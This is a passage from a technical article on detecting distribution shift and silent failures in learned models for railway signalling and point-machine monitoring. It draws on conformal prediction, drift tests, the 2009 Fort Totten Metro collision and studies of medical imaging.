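1. Train a detector, or take an existing one, and stop changing it.
2. Run it on the calibration images and match its boxes to the marked signals.
3. For each match, measure how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on the worst of its four sides. This distance is the score.
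4. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
5. Widen every future box by that distance on all four sides.

With 1,000 matches and $\alpha = 0.1$, the fourth step selects the 901st smallest score. If that score is 6 pixels, a predicted box of 20 by 40 pixels becomes 32 by 52. The widened box then has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the whole next matched signal. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that this kind of guarantee holds for any model, however poor, although a poor model needs wide margins.

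The researchers tried three ready-made detectors, using 1,914 images for calibration and 1,500 for testing. They also trained two of the detectors further on 1,414 images, which left 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The target was always 90 per cent. In the table, a stretch of 1.5 means the widened boxes are about 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the originals.

| Detector | Matched signals covered | Stretch for matched signals | Stretch when missed signals count |
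|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, ready-made | 93% | 1.35 | Unattainable |
| DETR, ready-made | 99% | 1.81 | Unattainable |
| DiffusionDet, ready-made | 92% | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, trained further | 94% | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, trained further | 95% | 1.61 | 3.36 |

All five detectors met the target for matched signals. The 99 per cent coverage is surprisingly high, since the theory predicts only just above 90 per cent on average. A small number of matches or a difference between the calibration and test images could explain it.

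### Signals outside the guarantee

The figures for matched signals exclude every signal the detector missed. If a detector finds 60 of 100 signals and its widened boxes cover 90 per cent of those, the boxes cover only 54 of the 100.

For the last column of the table, the researchers used a generalisation called conformal risk control. The loss for an image is the share of its signals that no widened box fully covers. The method then picks the smallest margin $\lambda$ for which

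$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the calibration images. If the detector reports nothing in an image that contains a signal, the loss is 1 whatever the margin. For two of the ready-made detectors this happened so often that no margin could meet the target. YOLOv5m, which had needed the smallest margins for matched signals, needed boxes 13 times as wide and as tall once missed signals counted, because it found so few of them.

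Even this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because images without signals have a loss of zero and lower the average. If 40 per cent of images were empty, an average loss of 10 per cent would allow an average loss of about 17 per cent in the images that contain signals. The collection may also contain too few difficult signals, since a frame could be included only if a detector had found something in it.

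Some of the same researchers later addressed missed signals in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025). Their method first calibrates the confidence threshold below which the detector discards a box, and then the margins. Lowering the threshold recovers faint signals but adds false alarms, which the guarantee doesn't limit. The method still assumes that calibration and operating images come from the same distribution.

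New equipment breaks that assumption. Suppose the margins cover 90 per cent of old signals but only 40 per cent of a new design, which makes up 20 per cent of the signals a train passes. Overall coverage is then

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 80\%$$

The calibration images can't reveal the loss, because they show only old signals. Recalibrating on the new mixture would restore 90 per cent overall, but that could mean 95 per cent for old signals and 70 per cent for new ones.

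Calibrating each design separately avoids this, if enough examples exist. The position in step 4 must not exceed $n$, which requires $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$. That is nine signals for 90 per cent coverage and 999 for 99.9 per cent. With fewer, the only valid margin is infinite. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so with nine signals there is a 13 per cent chance that the true coverage is below 80 per cent.

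Road images show how large the effect is when the conditions change but the objects don't. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calibrated a detector's confidence threshold on images from clear days so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of objects. At night it missed 28 to 36 per cent. Separate thresholds for night images restored the 20 per cent limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The vehicle would also have to detect the current conditions to use the right threshold, and the team's camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably identify fog.

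### Weights and feedback

Engineers can correct the margins for covariate shift with the density ratio $w(x)$, the same ratio that corrects test results by reweighting. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration score $i$ the weight

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

and place the remaining weight, $w(x)/(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x))$, on an infinite score that stands for the new input $x$. The margin is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches $1-\alpha$.

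Researchers tested weighted margins on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, repeating the experiment 5,000 times with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Ordinary margins covered 90.2 per cent of cases without a shift and 82.2 per cent with one. Weighted margins brought coverage back to 90.8 per cent. The researchers knew the exact ratio because they created the shift themselves. On a railway, engineers would have to estimate it, and according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the guarantee needs the ratio to be exact or very close.

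The method also requires overlap. With 999 calibration examples of weight 1, the infinite score gets more than 10 per cent of the total weight once $w(x)$ exceeds 111. The margin then becomes infinite, which at least shows that the calibration data can't support an answer. But if the estimated ratio is too low, the method returns an ordinary-looking margin even for a machine that the calibration data doesn't cover.

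Very uneven weights reduce the effective size of the calibration sample long before that point. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for this size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. In the earlier example of a machine type that supplies 1 per cent of the test recordings but half of those in operation, 1,000 recordings have an effective sample size of only about 40.

Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither overlap nor a density ratio. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) changes its working error rate after each prediction:

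$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. Because $\alpha_t$ never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1, adding up the updates shows that the error rate over $T$ predictions is within $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target, however the data change. For 10,000 predictions, this is about one percentage point.

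A guarantee on the long-run average error rate still allows a week with many errors. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, the method could make 12 errors in a row on a new signal design before its margin became infinite. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) later gave bounds for shorter periods.

The more serious limitation is that the method needs feedback after each prediction on whether the prediction was right. A model that predicts arrival times gets this feedback within the hour. A model that finds signals gets none unless somebody labels the images, and a fault detector gets it only when staff inspect the machine.

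### Comparing two batches

Drift tests need no correct answers, only a batch of reference inputs and a batch of recent ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement at a time, such as the duration of a movement of the points. Let $F(x)$ and $G(x)$ be the shares of old and new recordings with a value of at most $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

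For large batches of $n$ and $m$ recordings, the test reports a change at significance level $\alpha$ if

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\alpha/2)}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

At the 5 per cent level with 200 recordings in each batch, the observed gap must exceed about 0.136. If a set of points moves 20 times a day, collecting the new batch takes ten days.

A gap of 0.136 is large. Suppose all the old machines take less than 4 seconds, and a tenth of the new batch comes from a type that takes 5 seconds. The true gap between the distributions is only 0.1, so the test will usually not detect the change. A simple check for movements longer than any in the old data would catch the first 5-second movement. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is better at detecting a general slowing of the machines than a few strange recordings.

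Testing many measurements makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measurements, each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which is to test each measurement at $5/20 = 0.25$ per cent. This raises the gap required for an alarm from 0.136 to 0.183.

Separate tests also miss changes in how measurements relate to each other. Suppose that on the old machines long movements draw high currents, while on the new ones long movements draw low currents. The overall distributions of duration and current could be identical in both batches. A kernel two-sample test can detect this because it compares whole recordings, using a similarity function $k$ that is close to 1 for similar recordings and to 0 for very different ones:

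$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are old recordings and $y$ and $y'$ are new ones. The result is zero if old and new recordings resemble each other as much as recordings within each group do. To test whether a positive value could be due to chance, engineers shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculate the value each time. If the recordings are exchangeable, the value from the real labels should be typical of the values from the shuffled ones.

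Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old recordings from new ones and test it on recordings left out of its training. If the test set has 100 of each, the classifier must get at least 113 of the 200 right to show a change at the 5 per cent level. The same kind of classifier is used to estimate the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound. Engineers can also examine the recordings it most confidently labels as new to help explain what has changed.

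*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such methods on several datasets with artificial shifts of different sizes. Two-sample tests did best when a pretrained classifier first reduced each input to a few numbers. Classifiers that separate old data from new were more useful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. Like detectors that measure distances between features, the best method can miss a shift if the pretrained classifier discards the information that changed.

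### Testing after every recording

A railway that runs a test at the 5 per cent level every week should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this by accumulating evidence from each recording, so engineers can check the result at any time.

*WATCH* (2025) describes one family of these, conformal test martingales, as betting against exchangeability. Let $u$ be the share of earlier scores that are lower than the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, after each recording, multiplies it by a function of $u$ that averages 1 over that range, such as $0.5 + u$. The gambler's expected profit is therefore zero if the scores are exchangeable.

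*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) identifies Ville's inequality as the basis of such tests. The inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches $c$ to at most $1/c$. A test that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. If new recordings start to fall in the top tenth, the capital grows by about 45 per cent each time and passes 20 after nine recordings.

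The alarm is this fast only if the change comes early. While nothing changes, this gambler typically loses about 4.4 per cent of its capital per recording. After 1,000 normal recordings the capital is around $10^{-20}$, and a change at that point takes about 130 recordings to trigger the alarm instead of nine. The new recordings also join the pool of earlier scores, so they gradually stop looking unusual. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that long delays are a general weakness of the standard method.

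Engineers can restart the bet whenever the capital falls below 1, but a false alarm will then happen eventually, and they can guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms. For an average of at least 10,000 recordings, they need an alarm threshold of 10,000. Capital that grows by 45 per cent per recording reaches this threshold after about 25 recordings.

If the model keeps learning in service, its updates can alter the scores, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that anything on the railway has changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* examines how far we can rely on the assumption of exchangeable scores when the scores come from the model under test.

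### Harmful and harmless shifts

Railway recordings are rarely exchangeable over a whole year. Cold weather thickens grease, timetables change and leaves fall, so a sensitive drift test may correctly raise an alarm every autumn even though the fault detector works as well as before. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore treats the response to an alarm, such as retraining, as a separate decision.

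Engineers mostly want to know about harmful shifts, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as those that raise the model's expected loss too far:

$$R_{\text{operation}} - R_{\text{training}} > \varepsilon$$

Labelled recordings allow a direct test of whether a model's error rate has risen. Larger increases are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one sequential test, the expected delay falls as the rise in loss grows. In a simple test at the 5 per cent level, about 40 labelled recordings give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent. The same chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 4 per cent requires about 450.

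Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same change in the data can come from the population or from a fault in the system that prepares the model's inputs. Average motor current might rise because the railway now moves its heavier points more often, or because a software update rescaled the readings. Their method reproduces each kind of change on older, labelled data and measures its effect on the model. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. The method needs labelled data on which engineers can imitate the change, and they may have none for a machine with a new current curve.

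### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate the accuracy itself from unlabelled inputs. The simplest, which *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses for comparison, relies on the model's average confidence. Average thresholded confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), corrects for a model that is generally too confident or not confident enough. It first finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of test inputs with higher confidence equals the model's test accuracy. Its estimate for operation is the share of new inputs above the same threshold:

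$$\widehat{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_k p_k(x_i) > t\big]$$

For example, a fault detector might be right about 95 per cent of test recordings and have a confidence above 0.80 on 95 per cent of all test recordings. If its confidence exceeds 0.80 on only 88 per cent of this month's recordings, its estimated accuracy on them is 88 per cent.

The estimate can be wrong when the detector is confident in its mistakes. If it labels every recording from a new machine "healthy" with 97 per cent confidence, every score exceeds the 0.80 threshold and the estimated accuracy is 100 per cent, even if the detector misses every fault. According to the 2022 paper, no method can estimate accuracy perfectly from unlabelled inputs without an assumption about the kind of shift.

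Other methods use disagreement between models. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) argues that tests that flag any shift raise too many alarms about harmless ones, and tracks disagreement instead. Its method provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the change. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), some recent methods train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, while others adapt to mild covariate shifts and raise an alarm only for extreme ones or for concept shift.

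Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, created harmful shifts by adding different combinations of haze and blur to images of German road signs. Haze of strength $\epsilon$ replaces each pixel $x$ with $(1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon C$, where $C$ is the colour of the haze. They measured the sign classifier's accuracy on each degraded set and used it to assign the set a safety level. In their illustration, accuracy above 90 per cent could mean normal operation and accuracy below 20 per cent an emergency stop. They then trained a second model to predict the safety level from the image.

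This approach tests whether a change in the data is harmful rather than whether the data is unfamiliar. A railway could use it for fog or a dirty lens. It is less promising for a new signal head, because engineers have to know what the signal head looks like before they can simulate it. If they do know, they can test the signal-reading model directly on the simulated images.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) leaves two options when both the inputs and the correct answers may have changed: measuring coverage with labels from the new conditions or justifying it with an extra assumption. A railway can often collect enough labels to measure error rates of a few per cent, but this becomes much harder at the lower rates that safety functions require.

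### Failure-free hours

The French signal study concludes that conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach low enough risk levels. By the earlier formula, an error rate of one in a million would need at least 999,999 exchangeable calibration examples.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers count hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, this probability must be at most 5 per cent, so

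$$T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below $10^{-8}$ per hour, the upper limit for safety integrity level 4, takes $3 \times 10^8$ hours of operation without failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and $4.6 \times 10^8$ hours for 99 per cent confidence. One unit would need about 34,000 years to reach $3 \times 10^8$ hours, and 10,000 identical units would need about three and a half years. A single failure during that time would raise the 95 per cent requirement to about $4.7 \times 10^8$ hours.

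Conventional signalling has run for long enough that the calculation can be attempted. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, estimated that four types of interlocking and the onboard units of ETCS had together run for $7.1 \times 10^8$ hours without an accident caused by an unsafe failure. He counted one accident instead of zero, which put the accident rate at about $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. The 95 per cent rule would give an upper limit of $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour.

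Most unsafe failures don't cause accidents, however, and the standards set limits for failures. Short found almost no published data on unsafe failures, so he borrowed a ratio from signals passed at danger. In Britain, about one in 500 of the potentially dangerous cases led to an accident. He assumed between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures of signalling equipment per accident, which gave an unsafe failure rate of $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ per hour, the range for level 2. The equipment may be safer than this, but the evidence can't show it. Including the many systems for which he had no figures might bring the rate down to about $10^{-8}$, but he calls this conjecture.

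Ladkin and Littlewood also require that someone detects every failure. Short doubts that this happens in practice, because if a signal wrongly shows a proceed aspect when nobody is there to see it, the failure will probably go unrecorded.

Past operating hours are also not reliable evidence about the future unless the inputs keep the same distribution, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode. The operating records contain no such combination, but if a new installation occasionally produces it, the software will fail there despite its excellent history. They also describe software whose developer was sure that it didn't depend on satellite positioning. When assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

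For a learned model, a new type of point machine changes the inputs far more than one rare combination would. The railway can't count hours on the old machines towards the new type without evidence that the model behaves the same way on both. If the railway installs 500 of the new machines, they will take 68 years to accumulate $3 \times 10^8$ hours, and the railway will probably replace them before then.

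## Silent failure

Counting failure-free hours works only if somebody notices the failures, and learned models can fail without anyone noticing. A silent failure is a wrong output that neither the model, its monitors nor its operators flag in time to prevent the harm it could cause. The definition has four parts:

1. The output is wrong.
2. It looks normal, with the usual format, a plausible value and ordinary confidence.
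3. No monitor raises an alarm that leads to a response.
4. Nobody learns the correct answer until it is too late to act on it.

Research on learned models often uses "silent" more narrowly. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) calls an error silent if the model is as confident as when it is right. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses the word for confident errors that a system accepts automatically. But a confident error does no harm if a separate monitor catches it, and a low-confidence error can go unnoticed if nobody checks the confidence score.

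How soon a correction must arrive depends on the task. A passenger train at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop and covers that distance in 18 seconds if it doesn't brake, so a correction 20 seconds after the model misreads a red signal may be useless. If a worn point machine will run for another month, an inspection next week is soon enough.

### Silent errors and dangerous errors

A failure can be wrong-side (dangerous), silent (unnoticed), both, or neither. A wrong-side failure that is not silent may be noticed in time to prevent harm.

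| | Somebody notices in time | Nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| Right-side | A track circuit loses power and an empty section shows as occupied. The signaller sees that the signal won't clear. | A camera model reads steady green as blinking green. The train slows down for no reason. |
| Wrong-side | An occupied section shows as clear. The signaller sees the train vanish from the panel and stops traffic. | A camera model reads red as yellow. Nothing contradicts it before the train passes the signal. |

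A railway can reduce wrong-side failures through fail-safe design and silent failures through monitoring. Silent right-side errors do little harm, but they can have the same cause as dangerous ones. For example, LED flicker can make a steady green signal appear to blink, so that a train slows without a reason. The same flicker can make a steady yellow signal appear to blink, which is a wrong-side failure. If staff investigated the unexplained slowing, they might find the flicker before it affected a yellow signal.

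### Empty results and ignored alarms

A signal detector returns a list of boxes, one for each signal in the image. If it misses the only signal, it returns an empty list, wrongly indicating that there is no signal. This error looks normal because an empty list is the correct output for plain track, and most images may contain no signal. On a line where 90 per cent of images contain no signal, a detector that always returned an empty list would be right 90 per cent of the time.

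Many monitors can't detect a missed signal. If the detector draws no box, there is no confidence score for a monitor to check and no box for conformal prediction to widen. Comparing the detections with a map of signal positions would reveal the miss, unless the signal is new and the map is out of date.

The definition above also counts a failure as silent if an alarm sounded but staff had learned to ignore it, because the outcome was the same as with no alarm. This case is harder to classify, since one could argue that a failure isn't silent if the monitor worked. The remedy is fewer false alarms, or someone with the time and authority to respond, rather than a new monitor as it would be if there were no alarm.

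### The collision near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to a track circuit that showed as vacant while a train stood on it, in a signalling system that contained no learned model.

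The track circuits on this line use a coded audio-frequency signal instead of a steady current. A transmitter at one end of a section sends the signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. The relay closes, showing the section as vacant, only if the receiver picks up a strong enough signal with the right code. An automatic system uses this information to send each train a permitted speed.

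Five days before the collision, a crew replaced the device that connects the transmitter to the rails with one from another manufacturer. They had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent before the relay would close. At that power, an unwanted oscillation in the transmitter produced a stray signal, which reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks, bypassing the rails. The stray signal was similar enough to the real one to keep the relay closed even when a train was present.

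The replacement apparently exposed an existing weakness by leading the crew to change the power, so the mix of manufacturers does not fully explain the failure. Investigators found that the same circuit detected trains at power settings of 30 and 60 per cent. When the Metro tested 96 other circuits, 20 had the same oscillation, and all 20 had only the original manufacturer's equipment.

For the next five days, the system failed to detect almost every train that crossed this section. Each undetected train received no speed command, which the system treats as a command to stop, but its momentum carried it into the next section, where the system detected it again and it continued normally. The NTSB found no record of any driver reporting this.

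On 22 June, traffic was heavy and one train entered the section at only about 40 km/h. It stopped with its whole length inside the 225-metre section. The system no longer detected the stopped train, so it sent the following train a permitted speed of 89 km/h. The driver of the following train used the emergency brake, but the stopped train had come into full view only 143 metres ahead. Even if the driver had braked at that moment, the trains would have collided at about 39 km/h.

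### Why nobody intervened

The Metro had several ways of finding the fault before the collision.

| Check | Result | Why it did not help |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's test after the replacement | The crew leader recalled that the circuit detected test connections at three points | In tests after the collision, it detected them reliably only near the transmitter |
| Crew watching the first trains | The crew noticed no problem | Recorded data show that the circuit missed the first train |
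| Routine quarterly test | Passed | The procedure required one test connection, near the transmitter |
| Work order for the circuit, which kept flickering between vacant and occupied | Opened the same morning | Nobody worked on it before the collision |
| Alarms in the control centre | The software would have issued one each time it noticed a false reading | It classed them as minor and deleted them after 60 seconds |
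| Software that searches past data for missed trains | Available since a similar failure in 2005 | The Metro had no records of regular use |

Each week, the control centre received about 3,000 alarms for circuits that seemed wrongly vacant and 5,000 for circuits that seemed wrongly occupied, or one alarm every 76 seconds on average. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. The false alarms hid the true ones, as with any detector of rare events. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

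The software also deleted a train from the display if all signs of it disappeared for 30 seconds. This removed more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week that were created by flickering circuits, but it could also remove a real train without raising an alarm.

The Metro had experienced this kind of failure before. In 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains, and the drivers behind them stopped, by their own estimates, only about 15 and 6 metres short. Engineers replaced every component of the circuit without finding the cause, and the Metro issued a notice that technicians must also test circuits in the middle. None of the technicians investigators interviewed after the Fort Totten collision knew of the new procedure.

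The Fort Totten receiver applied a fixed rule to the strength and code of a signal. After the equipment changed, an occupied section produced an input that met the rule for a vacant one. Similarly, an LED signal can produce an image that a learned model associates with another aspect. The accident shows that all four parts of a silent failure can occur together in safety-critical railway equipment and persist for days. It can't show how often learned models fail this way, or whether one would have done better or worse than the receiver.

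### New scanners and old thresholds

Medical imaging provides better measurements of silent failure in learned models because hospitals replace scanners and update their software, and later diagnoses or expert panels show which of the models' answers were wrong.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google model on the mammograms of 115,973 women in Britain. The model scores each case and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score passes a threshold. It recommended recalling 6.3 per cent of women scanned on one manufacturer's older machine and 10.9 per cent of those scanned on the same manufacturer's newer one. Kelly and colleagues attribute the increase to the change of machine, though the two groups of women may also have differed.

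The model then ran alongside normal screening at 12 sites in London, without affecting anyone's care. Its thresholds had been set using images from about 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. The table compares its recall rates with those of the first human reader.

| Period | Service 1, model | Service 1, human | Service 2, model | Service 2, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
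| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers noticed the problem after about two weeks because they were checking recall rates. They aimed to keep the model's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. The adjustment achieved this at the first service but not the second. New scanners were one of several changes since 2016. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients varied from week to week.

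The model's AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.98 in both the older data and the trial, so it did not reveal a problem. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random cancer above a random healthy case, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two patients with a disease score 0.9 and 0.7, two healthy patients score 0.4 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. If a new scanner halves every score, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1, but the model now misses both patients with the disease.

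Something similar happened in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, who trained two models on images from one US hospital and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. At the original hospital, one model detected 42 per cent of cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected 0.8 per cent (one patient in 121), and the other model detected none. Yet the first model ranked oedema cases well, with an AUROC above 0.82. The hospitals differed in patients, imaging positions and equipment, so the scanner alone can't explain the drop. The researchers could measure the drop because several radiologists had labelled the Stanford images.

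The mammography model's errors were easier to notice because it recalled too many women. A rise in missed cancers would have been much harder to see in the recall rate. In the older data, the model recalled 6.5 per cent of women and found cancer in 0.93 per cent. If it had missed half of those cancers and nothing else had changed, the recall rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Chance alone typically moves the recall rate by about 0.4 points in a group of 3,678, the number of women screened under the original threshold.

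Software updates can have similar effects. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulated an update that made a scanner's images sharper. The balance between missed cases and false alarms changed suddenly and substantially, but an automatic correction of the model's outputs soon restored it. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined a software update for ultrasound machines. Some models for diagnosing breast cancer showed great potential to work with both versions, while others generalised poorly.

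A laboratory can find such changes without waiting for diagnoses. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests processing some slides on both the old and new systems and comparing the model's outputs. Any difference must come from the equipment or software, because the tissue is the same. Matching outputs can still be wrong, since the model may make the same mistake on both systems.

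### Confidence as an error detector

If models were reliably less confident when wrong, fewer of their errors would be silent. Researchers test this with another version of AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

In the chest X-ray study, between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the models reported were false. The models' confidence separated true findings from false ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69, depending on the model and hospital. In Hanoi, 57 per cent of one model's reported findings were false, and among the more confident half, 42 per cent were still false. Confidence was a better guide to missed findings, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84.

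Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. They measured how much each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector that already used confidence. The results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in AUROC at any hospital, and for one model in Hanoi, adding the measure made the detector worse. The change of hospital had affected the detector as well as the model. Among answers of equal confidence, maps that concentrated on the chest were slightly more common for wrong answers at the original hospital, but more common for correct ones in Hanoi.

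Railway staff might hope to catch errors by checking the model's least confident answers by hand. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) examined images that models classified correctly at first but wrongly after mild changes. It ranked images by the model's confidence in the unaltered version and counted how many of these failures were among the lowest-ranked.

| Images checked | Failures caught, first image set | Failures caught, second image set |
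|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% by confidence | 41% | 21% |
| Lowest 20% by confidence | 58% | 36% |

Randomly checking 10 or 20 per cent of the images would catch about the same share of the failures, so confidence is clearly useful. But even if staff used it to choose a fifth of the images to check, they would miss 42 per cent of the failures in the first set and 64 per cent in the second. An alternative score in the same study did somewhat better, missing 33 and 55 per cent.

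More elaborate methods of predicting errors have brought only modest gains. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that they rarely outperform simple confidence scores, and that no single score was best throughout a medical benchmark with distribution shifts. Shin and Kim report that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs are consistently worse at predicting errors than simple confidence scores.

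Shin and Kim's detector combines confidence with a distance. It measures how far an input's features lie from those of training images in the predicted category, using only the part of the features that varies least among correctly classified training images. In 382 of the 385 combinations of network and shift they tested, it ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone. The gains were largest on natural changes in photographs, rather than artificial blur and noise. They were small where confidence already worked well, with AUROC rising by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one network. The detector is probably worth adding, since it needs no retraining and rarely makes the ranking worse, but most of the confident errors would remain.

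### Conditions that favour silence

A plausible output format makes errors harder to notice. The chest X-ray models gave "no oedema", an ordinary answer, to nearly every patient who had oedema. The format can also make a monitor fail. *CURE-OOD* (2026) studied models that predict patients' survival from scans. Many monitors treat a higher raw score as a sign of a familiar input, but in these models a high score means a high risk. Changes in scan settings tended to raise the scores, so a monitor could rate the changed scans as more familiar than normal ones. It is a strong inference that signal detectors and point-machine models would fail in the same way, since their wrong answers have the same format as their right ones.

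Errors are also more likely to stay silent when the model and its monitor use the same features. Write $\phi$ for the features of an input and $s(\phi)$ for the model's confidence. A small change $\delta$ in the features alters the confidence by approximately

$$s(\phi + \delta) - s(\phi) \approx \nabla s(\phi) \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla s$ is the direction in which confidence rises fastest. If $\delta$ is at right angles to this direction, confidence barely changes. One network that Shin and Kim examined has 768 features, so there are 767 independent directions in which a small change hardly affects confidence. This doesn't prove that errors lie in those directions, and it applies only to small changes.

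Their experiments with image classifiers provide more direct evidence of the overlap. A distance-based monitor used alone improved by 5.6 percentage points of AUROC when it compared an input only with training images of the predicted category, instead of with all training images. When they combined the monitor with confidence, the improvement shrank to about 0.2 points, because confidence already contained most of the same information.

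A second monitor helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a monitor catches 80 per cent of its errors, leaving undetected errors in 0.4 per cent of cases. A second monitor that independently catches 80 per cent of the rest reduces this to 0.08 per cent. If the second monitor relies on the same features as the first and catches only 10 per cent of what the first missed, 0.36 per cent remains. Conventional signalling had the same problem at Fort Totten, where the control centre's display and the system that set train speeds both depended on the faulty track circuit.

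Delays in learning the correct answer are well documented. Kelly and colleagues needed 39 months of follow-up to establish which women had cancer, so they monitored the recall rate instead. Automation can also remove a source of correct answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if radiologists stop writing reports, hospitals can no longer compare a model's reports with theirs. It adds that staff report few adverse events involving medical devices, and suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the model classifies as normal.

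A point-machine model could create the same gap if staff inspected only the machines it flagged. They would learn about false alarms within days but about missed faults only when the points failed. This is an inference about how a railway would use such a model, though the unknown miss rate for EbiSwitch machines in Ci and colleagues' study shows how the gap arises.

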